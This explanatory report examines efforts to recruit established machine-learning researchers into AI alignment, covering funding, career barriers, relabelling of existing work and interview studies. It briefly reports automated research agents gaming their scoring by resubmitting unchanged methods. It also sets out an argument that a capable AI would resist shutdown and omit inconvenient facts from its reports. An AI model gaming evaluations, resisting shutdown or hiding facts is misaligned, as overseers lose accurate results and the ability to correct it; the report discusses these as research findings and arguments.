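# Recruiting established machine-learning researchers into AI alignment research: organisations, benchmarks and incentives

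## What is being attempted, and why with experienced researchers?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Some of this research addresses faults that are already observable, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's mistake, or a model earning a high training score without doing the task (reward hacking). Another part, scalable oversight, studies how people can supervise systems whose work they can no longer check themselves. AI safety is the wider field, which also includes robustness, monitoring and misuse. Many programmes recruit for AI safety as a whole and seldom report separate figures for alignment.

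Since about 2015, philanthropic funders, nonprofits, AI companies and the British government have tried to draw people who already work in machine learning (ML) into AI alignment research. They have offered grants, prizes, jobs, computing credits and conference workshops, and the nonprofit Arkose has offered one-to-one calls. These efforts are forms of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number or quality of people in a field. They target established researchers, meaning professors, postdocs, industry scientists and senior engineers with a publication record or a post in ML, rather than students and newcomers.

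### How a machine-learning career runs

A research career in ML depends on papers at three annual conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their role is similar to that of leading journals in biology. Authors submit a finished paper, a few anonymous peers score it, and a more senior reviewer recommends a decision. The three conferences together accepted about 12,300 main-track papers in 2025, up from about 3,700 in 2020, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026).

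A doctoral student needs several such papers to compete for a good post. In the United States, a new assistant professor then has about six years before the university decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent appointment. It bases that decision largely on publications, grants and letters from senior people in the same speciality. Industrial laboratories such as Google DeepMind hire from the same pool, and they usually pay more and have far more computing power than universities.

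Machine-learning papers usually show progress on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare methods or models. The classic example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, and much of the field changed methods within a few years. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers also rely on automated metrics. Some alignment questions have no benchmark, such as how to tell whether a model more capable than its examiners is hiding something, so researchers who work on them have no score to report.

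Funders can pay experienced researchers before or after they do the work. Push funding, such as grants and salaries, comes before the work, so the funder bears the risk that nothing comes of it. Pull funding pays for results, so the researcher bears that risk. An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever meets a stated goal. A recognition prize rewards work already done, and can influence what people work on next only if they expect more such awards.

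Whichever a funder uses, a list of recipients shows little about its effect. Suppose a programme pays ten professors. Six would have taken up alignment anyway, and two others relabel their existing robustness research as alignment and carry on as before. The funder can truthfully report ten grantees, but the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme, is two additional alignment researchers.

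### The attempts since 2015, and the size of the field

- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, makes a first round of AI safety grants, mostly to university researchers.
- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restates the worries as five technical problems, among them reward hacking and scalable oversight.
- 2016: The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at the University of California, Berkeley.
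- 2017: The AI Alignment Prize, an early cash contest, opens for entries.
- 2021: Open Philanthropy, a large funder now named Coefficient Giving, invites proposals for alignment work on deep-learning systems.
- 2022: The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, starts running contests and workshops for ML researchers.
- 2023: OpenAI announces grants for research on aligning systems more capable than people.
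- 2024: The Center for AI Safety opens SafeBench, a prize for new safety benchmarks.
- 2025: The UK AI Security Institute launches The Alignment Project, a grant fund that now exceeds £27 million.
- 2026: Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models.

Nobody keeps a register of technical AI safety researchers. One way to estimate their number is to search the web for organisations in the field, estimate each one's relevant staff from its website, and add up the results. For 2025 this gives about 70 organisations and 600 full-time equivalents, roughly double a similar estimate for 2022. The method misses people who do safety research at places that do not advertise it. It may not count a professor who spends half her time on alignment in an ordinary computer science department, so the total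 is least reliable for the people these programmes want to reach.

A second count, based on conference papers, is much larger. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model. They found 9,634 authors whose papers matched safety terms and no ethics terms, but only 1,233 of those had two or more papers in the set. A further 3,792 authors matched both kinds of terms. "Safety" here is again broader than alignment. Together, the two counts suggest that several hundred people work at organisations known for this research and more than a thousand have published on it more than once.

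Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of accepted papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers a year to 1,290. This may not mean that many established researchers switched to safety, for two reasons. First, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers to a growing number of authors, and over 70% of the increase to AI subfields, so newcomers could raise safety's share steeply without any established researcher changing topic. Second, Silva and Oduro had a language model classify each paper from its title and abstract, so the count could include old lines of work that researchers had relabelled as safety.

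### Arguments for and against experienced recruits

The main argument for recruiting experienced researchers is that the field has too few people who can supervise. The best recent evidence comes from MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with AI safety mentors, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Many had talented junior applicants they could not take on, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality drops. Organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision. The skill they found hardest to cultivate was research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions, scope projects well and set priorities without constant guidance. A professor who has run a laboratory for ten years has had a lot of practice at this.

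Recruiting a professor can also bring in their students. If a professor with five doctoral students moves to alignment, all six may move, and some of the students will later supervise others. The gain is smaller if those students would have found an alignment supervisor elsewhere. Established researchers can also lend the field credibility. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) credits the expert signatures with the credibility that made the letter famous. The letter was a political appeal, but a student choosing a thesis topic or a reviewer facing an unfamiliar kind of paper probably also notices who else works in the area.

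The MATS interviews support recruiting from outside the field less than they first seem to. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and its interviewees were short of people senior in safety, which is different from being senior in ML. Their strongest hiring signal was having worked with a candidate or hearing a recommendation from a colleague they trusted, and ordinary academic references carried little weight. A well-published computer-vision researcher has neither, and may need a year or more before she can supervise anyone on alignment. The leading AI companies mostly promote from within to fill roles for engineers who build safety measures into products.

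The kind of person in demand has also shifted. In its 2024 survey, MATS found that both small safety organisations and the safety teams at large laboratories most wanted "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an agenda someone else has set. Organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted "amplifiers", who manage other people and make them more productive. By late 2025, iterators were still the most sought after for technical research, but most technical organisations expected "connectors", who open new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, that would favour experienced recruits. A member of the MATS team told a reader that they had not expressly assessed how well the 2024 report had held up. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, identifies management and operations as the neglected jobs.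 In those jobs, a senior engineer who has run teams may be more useful than a distinguished theorist.

However, established researchers change direction less readily than newcomers, because they have students halfway through theses, grants with stated aims, and a reputation tied to a topic. They also have more old work to relabel as alignment, so the risk of paying for the same research under a new description is probably higher with them.

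Experienced researchers also cost more, and the salary of one senior scientist would pay several junior ones. Whether this counts against hiring the senior scientist depends on whether money or supervision is scarcer. If the MATS interviewees are right that supervision is scarcer, hiring more junior scientists achieves little until somebody can direct their work.

Clumsy outreach may also do harm. A scientist who first hears the case for alignment in its most alarming form, from someone who knows less ML than she does, may dismiss the subject for good and tell her colleagues so. This is plausible, but the evidence is only indirect. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. A large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, signed even though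 he "disagreed with almost every line". A pitch based on human extinction would therefore have failed to persuade most experts even in this sympathetic group, who signed because of other worries, such as misinformation or the pace of development. The study is a student paper without peer review, and because it covered only people who had signed, it cannot show how many others the letter repelled.

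### Would automated researchers make the recruits unnecessary?

A newer objection is that AI systems may soon do alignment research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the same shortage that recruiters face, of people to pursue promising directions. They built AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again. The agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The AI company Anthropic announced this result in April 2026.

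A broader test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, among them deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, that public benchmarks already measure. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, received a score and started again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

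closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that significantly damaged general ability, and hid one further benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

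For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Chen and colleagues implemented and scored their 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

The comparison was uneven, because the humans submitted once and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues note that taking the maximum of noisy results raises that figure. Anthropic presents the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and humans refine them. The size of the agents' lead also depends on how it is measured. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers'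 proposals averaged 20%. However, Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 fresh runs from a human idea and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others. The two sets performed about equally well. This suggests that an experienced person's opening suggestion adds little on problems of this sort. It does not show that human ideas are worthless, because the agents in both sets read the same published literature. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150.

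That lowers the value of recruiting ML researchers to raise scores on existing benchmarks. It matters much less for recruiting people to build benchmarks, since humans still picked the failures and set the rules in this study. The rules mattered, because monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Chen and colleagues gave the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog a broader title, in which automated researchers "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, but "well-characterized" better describes what they tested.

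Chen and colleagues selected the 28 for their experience in safety, so the group was not a sample of established ML researchers either. They concede that it may not represent the strongest people in alignment. Nobody tested whether the agents could supervise a group, set an agenda or judge research that has no score. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that alignment depends on many tasks of this last kind, and that automated work on them could look convincing while containing serious errors that humans and agents both miss. This is a stronger reason to want better judges than to want professors, because on this argument human reviewers miss the errors too.

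In the MATS interviews, senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools than junior ones because they recognised badly designed code and sent it back, while juniors often accepted it. It is a reasonable guess that the same holds for judging alignment research. The organisations also expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years. A doctorate takes about that long, so students who start now may find fewer such jobs when they finish. Recruiters who believe the forecast therefore have some reason to look for people who already have the experience.

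## What keeps an experienced researcher from changing field?

Established ML researchers may stay out of alignment because they doubt the risk, see no clear problem to start on, or fear a gap in their publications. They may also have students and grants to look after, have limited computing power, or worry about losing salary or their colleagues' respect. There are good statistics on professors' salaries, but most of the evidence on motives comes from conversations, interviews and forum posts.

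### Disbelief and distaste

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) is an informal record by Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen. He counted between 100 and 200 conversations, from brief chats to invited talks, mostly with PhD students and with only a handful of professors. He does not say how many of these academics later changed their research.

When Hobbhahn opened with human extinction, researchers took him less seriously, and some seemed to suspect a "Pascal's mugging", an argument that relies on a tiny probability of an enormous harm. They were more interested when he opened with a technical problem, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Many worried more about people misusing AI than about AI behaving in ways nobody intended, because they thought of AI as a tool that does what its user wants.

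The few postdocs and professors Hobbhahn met were the most dismissive, although some were intrigued. He offers three possible reasons: their status depended on their current field, they far outranked him, and they had watched earlier waves of AI hype collapse. A more senior messenger might reduce the difference in rank, and better AI systems should weaken the doubts about hype, but a professor's status would still depend on her current field. Hobbhahn found the conversations easier in 2022 than three years earlier, though he acknowledges that his pitch and standing had also improved.

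Even people who agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could contribute rarely changed what they did, so disbelief cannot be the only barrier, at least among the people he met. A separate set of 97 interviews with AI researchers examined persuasion more systematically.

### Problems too vague to start on

A researcher who is convinced that alignment matters still needs a project that a student could finish. A forum post, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, argues that a lack of concreteness may be keeping out excellent researchers who already think the problem is important. It calls for the field to define smaller problems that senior researchers who can mentor others could try. The post gives no cases or data, so its explanation is informed opinion.

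Two commenters raised good objections in the replies. One wrote that alignment lacks agreed problems because nobody has yet found the right ones, and that wishing for them does not help. The other warned that an oversimplified problem could mislead people into thinking alignment is easy.

The commenters also disagreed about whether clear problems would be enough. One thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, was well defined, but that people outside universities had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The post's author replied that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both may be right, since academics did well on an older version of the problem and companies moved faster on the newer one.

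Hobbhahn's experience gives the argument some support. He found it most helpful to suggest a topic close to a person's current work. For example, he would suggest research on designing rewards to someone in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. The distance was greater for someone in a narrow area of robotics. Benchmarks are a more formal way to reduce vagueness. The barrier is probably lower now than when he wrote, because newcomers can start from a much larger safety literature.

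### Publications, citations and tenure

An experienced researcher knows which ideas have already failed in her speciality, has working code, and submits papers to reviewers who know her name. She loses some of these advantages when she changes topic, which researchers who study science call a pivot penalty.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines the penalty for changing discipline among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little expertise or reputation to lose. Applicants who switched still did worse in admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, although the evidence is only suggestive. Switchers who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research.

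Lost reputation is therefore only part of the penalty for moving, since people with almost no reputation to lose are also penalised. The result also suggests that a co-author already known in alignment could help a newcomer. However, the applicants were changing whole disciplines. An ML researcher who moves to alignment keeps most of her methods and submits to the same conferences, so her penalty is probably smaller.

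The academics Hobbhahn met knew that safety work might be hard to publish and that they could lose their colleagues' respect by doing it. They tended to ignore blog posts but would read a paper, even one without peer review. Alignment researchers, however, have often published their work as blog posts. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked them why, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports their answers. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write ML papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. As a result, a researcher from outside the field has fewer papers to build on and fewer reviewers who understand her work.

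Krueger's 2023 post *Publish or perish* urged alignment researchers to publish in academic venues, and prompted a long argument. One commenter thought that, for some projects, getting results into an ML conference could halve the amount of other useful work people did. Another replied that peer review exposes incomplete reasoning and duplicated work, and that authors have too little reason to publish because most of the benefit goes to other people. The second argument matters more for recruitment, because outside researchers are among those who benefit. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* argues that an academic career in alignment has since become easier, and the growth in conference papers is consistent with that.

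The remaining risk depends on whether the researcher has tenure. An assistant professor who publishes little for two years has used up a third of her six-year probation and could lose her post. A tenured professor would keep hers but might wait longer for promotion.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, respondents rated lack of time highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. They rated publication impact at 1.0 and career impact at 0.93, which might seem to contradict the idea that careers matter.

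But respondents were asked what hindered them from doing research with human participants, such as experiments on how people use chatbots. They already worked in the field, so the sample excluded anyone who had stayed out of it because of the career drawbacks. The low scores are therefore no evidence of how an outsider weighs a change of field.

### Students and existing grants

A professor can redirect her group only about as fast as students graduate and grants run out, because theses are already under way and grants are tied to stated aims. If she has five students on five-year doctorates, one leaves each year, and every replacement works on alignment, then three of the five will work on it after three years. These commitments delay a change of field more than they prevent it, and a recruiter who checks after a year may wrongly conclude that nothing has happened.

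There is little direct evidence on how much these duties matter. Students can also pull a professor towards the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" among students. In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some academics who study language processing into mechanistic interpretability. They also noted that funders need grant recipients.

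### Standing among colleagues

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has seen this from inside a computer science department, but he did not switch fields himself. In the panel discussion *Current Issues in AI Safety*, he says he had thought about existential risk for more than 15 years and that it helped bring him into AI.

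Some of the suspicion concerns the people in the field. Krueger has written that established researchers see overconfidence on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, because arguments there have depended on unproven claims, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods. A professor who finds alignment problems worthwhile could still not want her colleagues to associate her with this community.

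This barrier has clearly weakened. Applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much work in the field. However, that figure measures young people's interest in the field. The colleagues who write promotion letters are older and may have formed their opinion of the subject when it was fringe.

A popular topic can also lose support. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and like-minded funders for it. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own interpretability work. A professor who had moved her group into mechanistic interpretability would have reason to hesitate before changing field again.

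### Compute and access to models

Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. No ordinary computer science department can pay for that. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports median total research spending of $10.0 million a year among 57 American computing departments.

Much alignment research needs far less computing power. The tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, used only short training runs. One person whom Bo and colleagues interviewed estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. If that estimate is right, the $50,000 in credits that Thinking Machines offers would cover at least 50 papers.

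The shortage matters more for questions about the newest closed models, whose internal workings only their developers can examine. Krueger says many researchers feel that they must work in industry to study the best models, and that their work is less relevant without access. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more of it than academics do, so the barrier is partly a matter of perception. Computing credits would do little to help a researcher who wants to study the internal workings of a closed model.

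A company job might solve the access problem, but the company will have its own preferences about topics. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were on improving human feedback and 19 on mechanistic interpretability. Only one dealt with "model organisms", which are simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour that researchers build to study such behaviour. None dealt with risks from interactions between AI systems.

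Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern by how each topic affected a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness. Training on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Research that stops models from seeking power might make them less useful as autonomous agents. The companies had little reason to expand work on model organisms, interactions between systems, or systems that are safe by design. The count is now two years old and leaves out unpublished research, so it is a poor guide to current hiring. In 2024, though, a professor with one of those interests could have concluded from it that universities and philanthropic funders were more promising than companies.

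### Pay

Pay matters when moving into alignment means changing employer, since a researcher who changes topic within a university keeps the same salary. It can be a strong barrier for industry scientists, because a university or nonprofit may not match what they earn. Higher pay often draws professors into companies, where they may end up working on something other than alignment.

The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives median nine-month salaries for computing professors in the United States as of July 2025: $131,032 for assistant professors, $149,014 for associate professors and $203,943 for full professors. Professors often add summer pay from grants.

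The evidence on pay at other employers is much weaker. For frontier companies, Transformer reports only that the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. If we assume a stipend of $40,000, that salary would be about $200,000. A senior recruit would probably get more, because this is the median for all technical staff and excludes company shares. There seems to be no pay survey for AI safety nonprofits like the one for universities, so the useful figure is what they would have to offer to match a professor's current income.

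### One professor's options

The median salary for associate professors at American universities who have held that rank for less than eight years is $151,794, or about $185,500 with two summer months at the same rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one of these professors and her five students publish six papers a year. If the whole group changed topic at once and published no papers in the first year, three in the second and the usual six in the third, it would lose nine of the 18 papers it would otherwise have published.

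| Option | Salary | Publication gap over three years | Compute and model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her topic | About $185,500 with summer pay | None | What her university has |
| Relabel her topic | The same | None | The same, plus any credits for safety research |
| Put each new student on alignment | The same | Perhaps one or two papers | Enough for small open-weight models |
| Move the whole group at once | The same, but promotion may come later | Nine of 18 papers | Enough for small open-weight models |
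| Join a safety nonprofit | Needs about $185,500 to match | Depends on whether it publishes at conferences | Often better than a university |
| Join a frontier company | Perhaps $200,000 or more, plus shares | Depends on what the company lets her publish | Potentially the best, but varies by team |

The publication gap could cost her money by delaying her promotion. Full professors in their first years at that rank have a median salary of $197,247, which is $45,453 more than hers. If moving the whole group delayed her promotion by two years, she would lose up to about $91,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the two medians describe different people and the raise at promotion may be smaller than the difference between them.

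A less visible drawback of joining a company is that it may restrict what a researcher can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A researcher who could not publish her best work would find it harder to return to a university.

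The easiest way for an established researcher to do new alignment research seems to be to put each new student on it. A funder could make this easier by paying for the first such student, but it would then wait several years for the result. Relabelling her existing work as alignment research is even easier for the researcher.

### Why researchers relabel instead of refusing

Many of the people Hobbhahn spoke to asked how they could contribute, but often preferred to reframe their existing topic as safety. He thought this understandable given the risks a PhD student faces, and admitted he had once done it himself. Most did not mean to deceive anyone, but found a connection between their work and safety because they had a reason to find one.

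The incentive is easy to write down. Let *R* be what the alignment label brings a researcher, such as a grant. Let *V* be the value she places on doing the new work, *C* the cost of changing topic, and *p* the chance that the funder notices unchanged research and withholds the money. Her payoffs are:

- Refuse: 0
- Relabel: (1 − *p*)*R*
- Switch: *R* + *V* − *C*

Suppose a grant is worth $50,000 to her, switching field costs her $90,000, close to the cost of the delayed promotion above, and she values the new work at $10,000. She would lose $30,000 by switching. If the funder catches one relabelled project in ten, relabelling gains her $45,000 on average, so she relabels. If the funder catches every case, relabelling gains her nothing and switching still loses her money, so she has no reason to apply. Stricter checks alone would therefore lead her to refuse the grant rather than switch.

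If the funder also cuts her cost of switching to $40,000, perhaps by supporting a new student for longer, switching gains her $20,000. Relabelling still pays better unless the funder catches more than 60% of cases, so in this example the funder has to both cut her cost and catch relabelling.

One way to check whether a researcher has changed field or only relabelled her work is to remove every mention of safety from her paper and ask whether the experiment would have to change. Suppose a professor has long measured how well image classifiers cope with blurred photographs. If her new paper opens with the dangers of advanced AI but uses the same photographs and the same score, her research has not changed. It has changed if she now tests whether a monitoring system can catch a language model that is trying to hide sabotage, because the safety question determines the whole experiment.

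In conversation, Hobbhahn asked people what problem their research addressed, why it mattered for AI safety, and how their approach would help solve it. A researcher who has only changed how she describes her work will probably struggle with the last question. Other useful signs are what she has given up, such as an old project or a familiar benchmark, and what her newest students work on. These signs take two or three years to appear, so a professor who is changing her group one student at a time will at first look as if she has changed only the description.

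When researchers relabel their existing work as alignment research, the new label can be accurate. Hobbhahn found that academics had already done more relevant work on robustness and interpretability than he had expected. A funder may have good reason to pay for more of this work, but should not count the people already doing it as new alignment researchers.

The form of the funding affects the risk too. In the discussion under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter predicted that a university given money for a chair in the safety of advanced AI would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing, and add safety language to press releases and CVs. He thought it safer to fund a specific project by a named professor, because the funder can judge the project itself.

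Researchers can also describe safety work as something else. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about an adviser who cared only about better benchmark scores and more general AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions about AI's effects on society that the student thought were important, while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Anyone counting safety researchers by their titles and abstracts would probably miss this student.

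## Does one-to-one persuasion change what researchers work on?

Many people in two projects that held one-to-one conversations with ML researchers and professionals said the conversation had affected them, but few are known to have changed their research. If disbelief were the main thing keeping ML researchers out of alignment, a good conversation should bring some of them in. In the first project, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers in early 2022 and followed up roughly six months later to ask what had changed. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held 311 calls with ML professionals before it closed in 2025 for lack of money.

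### The 97 interviews

The project's website, *Interviews*, describes 92 of the 97 interviewees as a random selection from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021; the other five were recommended. Forty-five of the 97 were students, mostly doctoral, and only 15 were professors. The median h-index was 8, meaning eight papers with at least eight citations each. People who agree to a long conversation about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who decline.

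*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs, including a chief executive's, and then presented two arguments. The alignment argument is that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone might go wrong because nobody can yet turn that instruction into precise mathematics. The instrumental incentives argument is that such a system would have a reason to prevent people from shutting it off, since it could not reach its goal once shut off. If it needed human approval for a plan, it might leave inconvenient facts out of its memo.

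| Response | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected AI this capable to arrive eventually | 73 of 97 | 75% |
| Accepted the alignment argument | 55 of 95 | 58% |
| Accepted the instrumental incentives argument | 55 of 91 | 60% |
| Might be interested in alignment research | 13 of 55 | 24% |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, 5–6 months later | 42 of 82 | 51% |
| Reported a new action at work, 5–6 months later | 12 of 82 | 15% |

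The figures for the two arguments are generous, because they include anyone who accepted the argument at any point in the conversation. At least 18 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument also called it invalid at another point. The objections were mostly practical. Some researchers expected developers to test their systems and fix such faults before release, or thought that nobody would give an AI such a badly designed goal. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Seventeen considered misuse of AI the bigger problem.

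The figure of 24% who might be interested in alignment research is also too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. The 13 people who might be interested are 13% of all 97. Three more were already doing alignment research. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

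Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to researchers' interest in working on alignment. Among the 50 people with a clear answer to both questions, 9 of the 37 who accepted the argument were interested, compared with 4 of the 13 who did not accept it. The numbers are small and distorted by how Gates chose whom to ask, but there is no sign in them that persuading researchers of the argument makes them want to work on the problem.

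Gates suspected that many people had understood the question differently. They may have considered whether they could take on a project close to their existing research, based on their own idea of alignment, which for some meant ethics. Gates concluded that recruiters should offer concrete problems related to what a person already does, so that they can add an alignment project without changing the rest of their work. Hobbhahn had come to much the same view from his own conversations.

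The interview results are less consistent with Hobbhahn's impression that senior academics were the most dismissive. Researchers who accepted both arguments had higher h-indices on average and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was moderate (0.37 among 67 people), and Gates found it after making many comparisons without correcting for their number. Neither this result nor Hobbhahn's impression is a good guide to whom a recruiter should approach.

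### Changed beliefs and changed work

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Such a high response rate suggests that few of them resented the conversation. About half said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs. However, the question covered changes in either direction, so a researcher who had become more confident that the risk was exaggerated could also have answered yes.

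Of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 21 reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with 21 of the other 35. The conversation therefore seems to have affected the beliefs of doubtful researchers at least as often. Those who had accepted the argument were more likely to report a new action at work (nine of the 47, compared with three of the 35), but with only 12 people taking any action, this difference could easily be chance.

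During the interview, those 12 had either said they weren't interested in alignment research or given no answer. Of the 13 researchers who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the email half a year later, and none reported a new action. This may be chance, since if 15% of people take some action, a group of 11 will include none of them about one time in six. Still, the replies give recruiters no evidence that interest expressed in an interview leads to action.

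A better predictor was whether people said they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Gates asked 58 people this question, and 24 said yes. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later, and nobody who said no later reported a new action. Gates recommends asking the question at the end of a conversation. It may partly measure how agreeable a person is, because each researcher gave both this answer and the later report to the same interviewer.

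It is unclear what the 12 did. Gates acknowledges that a new action is hard to interpret and could, for example, mean getting a colleague involved. Some people who answered no added comments about projects or decisions, so they at least took the question to be about their work. The 15% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of respondents who had started alignment research because of the interview, and the true share could be zero. Six months may also be too soon for a professor's group to have changed topic.

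The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, and opinion has changed since. In a later survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Gates's second argument. A recruiter today probably needs to spend less time persuading researchers that the risk deserves attention and more time explaining what alignment researchers work on.

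### What ML researchers prefer to read

Gates and Collin Burns also tested which introductions to AI risk appealed to ML researchers. They showed eight texts and talks to about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each person rated every item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Posts by Jacob Steinhardt, an ML professor at Berkeley, came first for enjoyment, information and agreement. Gates's own talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, a professor who studies language models, came next. Items by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell came in the middle. An essay by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power did badly, although both were popular in the AI safety community. Carlsmith's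 talk came last for enjoyment and information, and tied for last with Cotra's essay for agreement. Cotra's essay did better on information, where it tied with the items by Schulman and Russell.

Gates and Burns concluded that materials the safety community likes may not work for ML researchers, and that the field needs more introductions by ML researchers for ML researchers. The ratings support the first conclusion better than the second. A talk by Paul Christiano ranked near Cotra's essay, although he is an ML researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. The raters' comments suggest that content and style mattered as well as the author's profession. Raters disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear, and wanted more empirical evidence.

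The sample is large enough to take the gap between Steinhardt and Carlsmith seriously, but not the ranking of the texts in the middle. The same people read all the texts in an order Gates and Burns chose, so an early text could have affected the ratings of later ones. Gates also had an entry in the contest, and it did well.

More importantly, nobody measured whether a text changed what a reader believed or did. One commenter on the results noticed that the two least popular items were also the most direct about existential risk. He was open to the idea that gentler introductions persuade more people, but thought they might also lead researchers to topics less relevant to that risk. Recruiters therefore face a trade-off, because an essay that makes alignment sound like ordinary robustness research will probably please more robustness researchers but give them less reason to change what they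 do.

### Arkose's 311 calls

Arkose turned such conversations into a recruitment service. It received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023 and began its calls that December. It said it served mid-career professionals but also offered calls to PhD students, so its results do not cover only established researchers.

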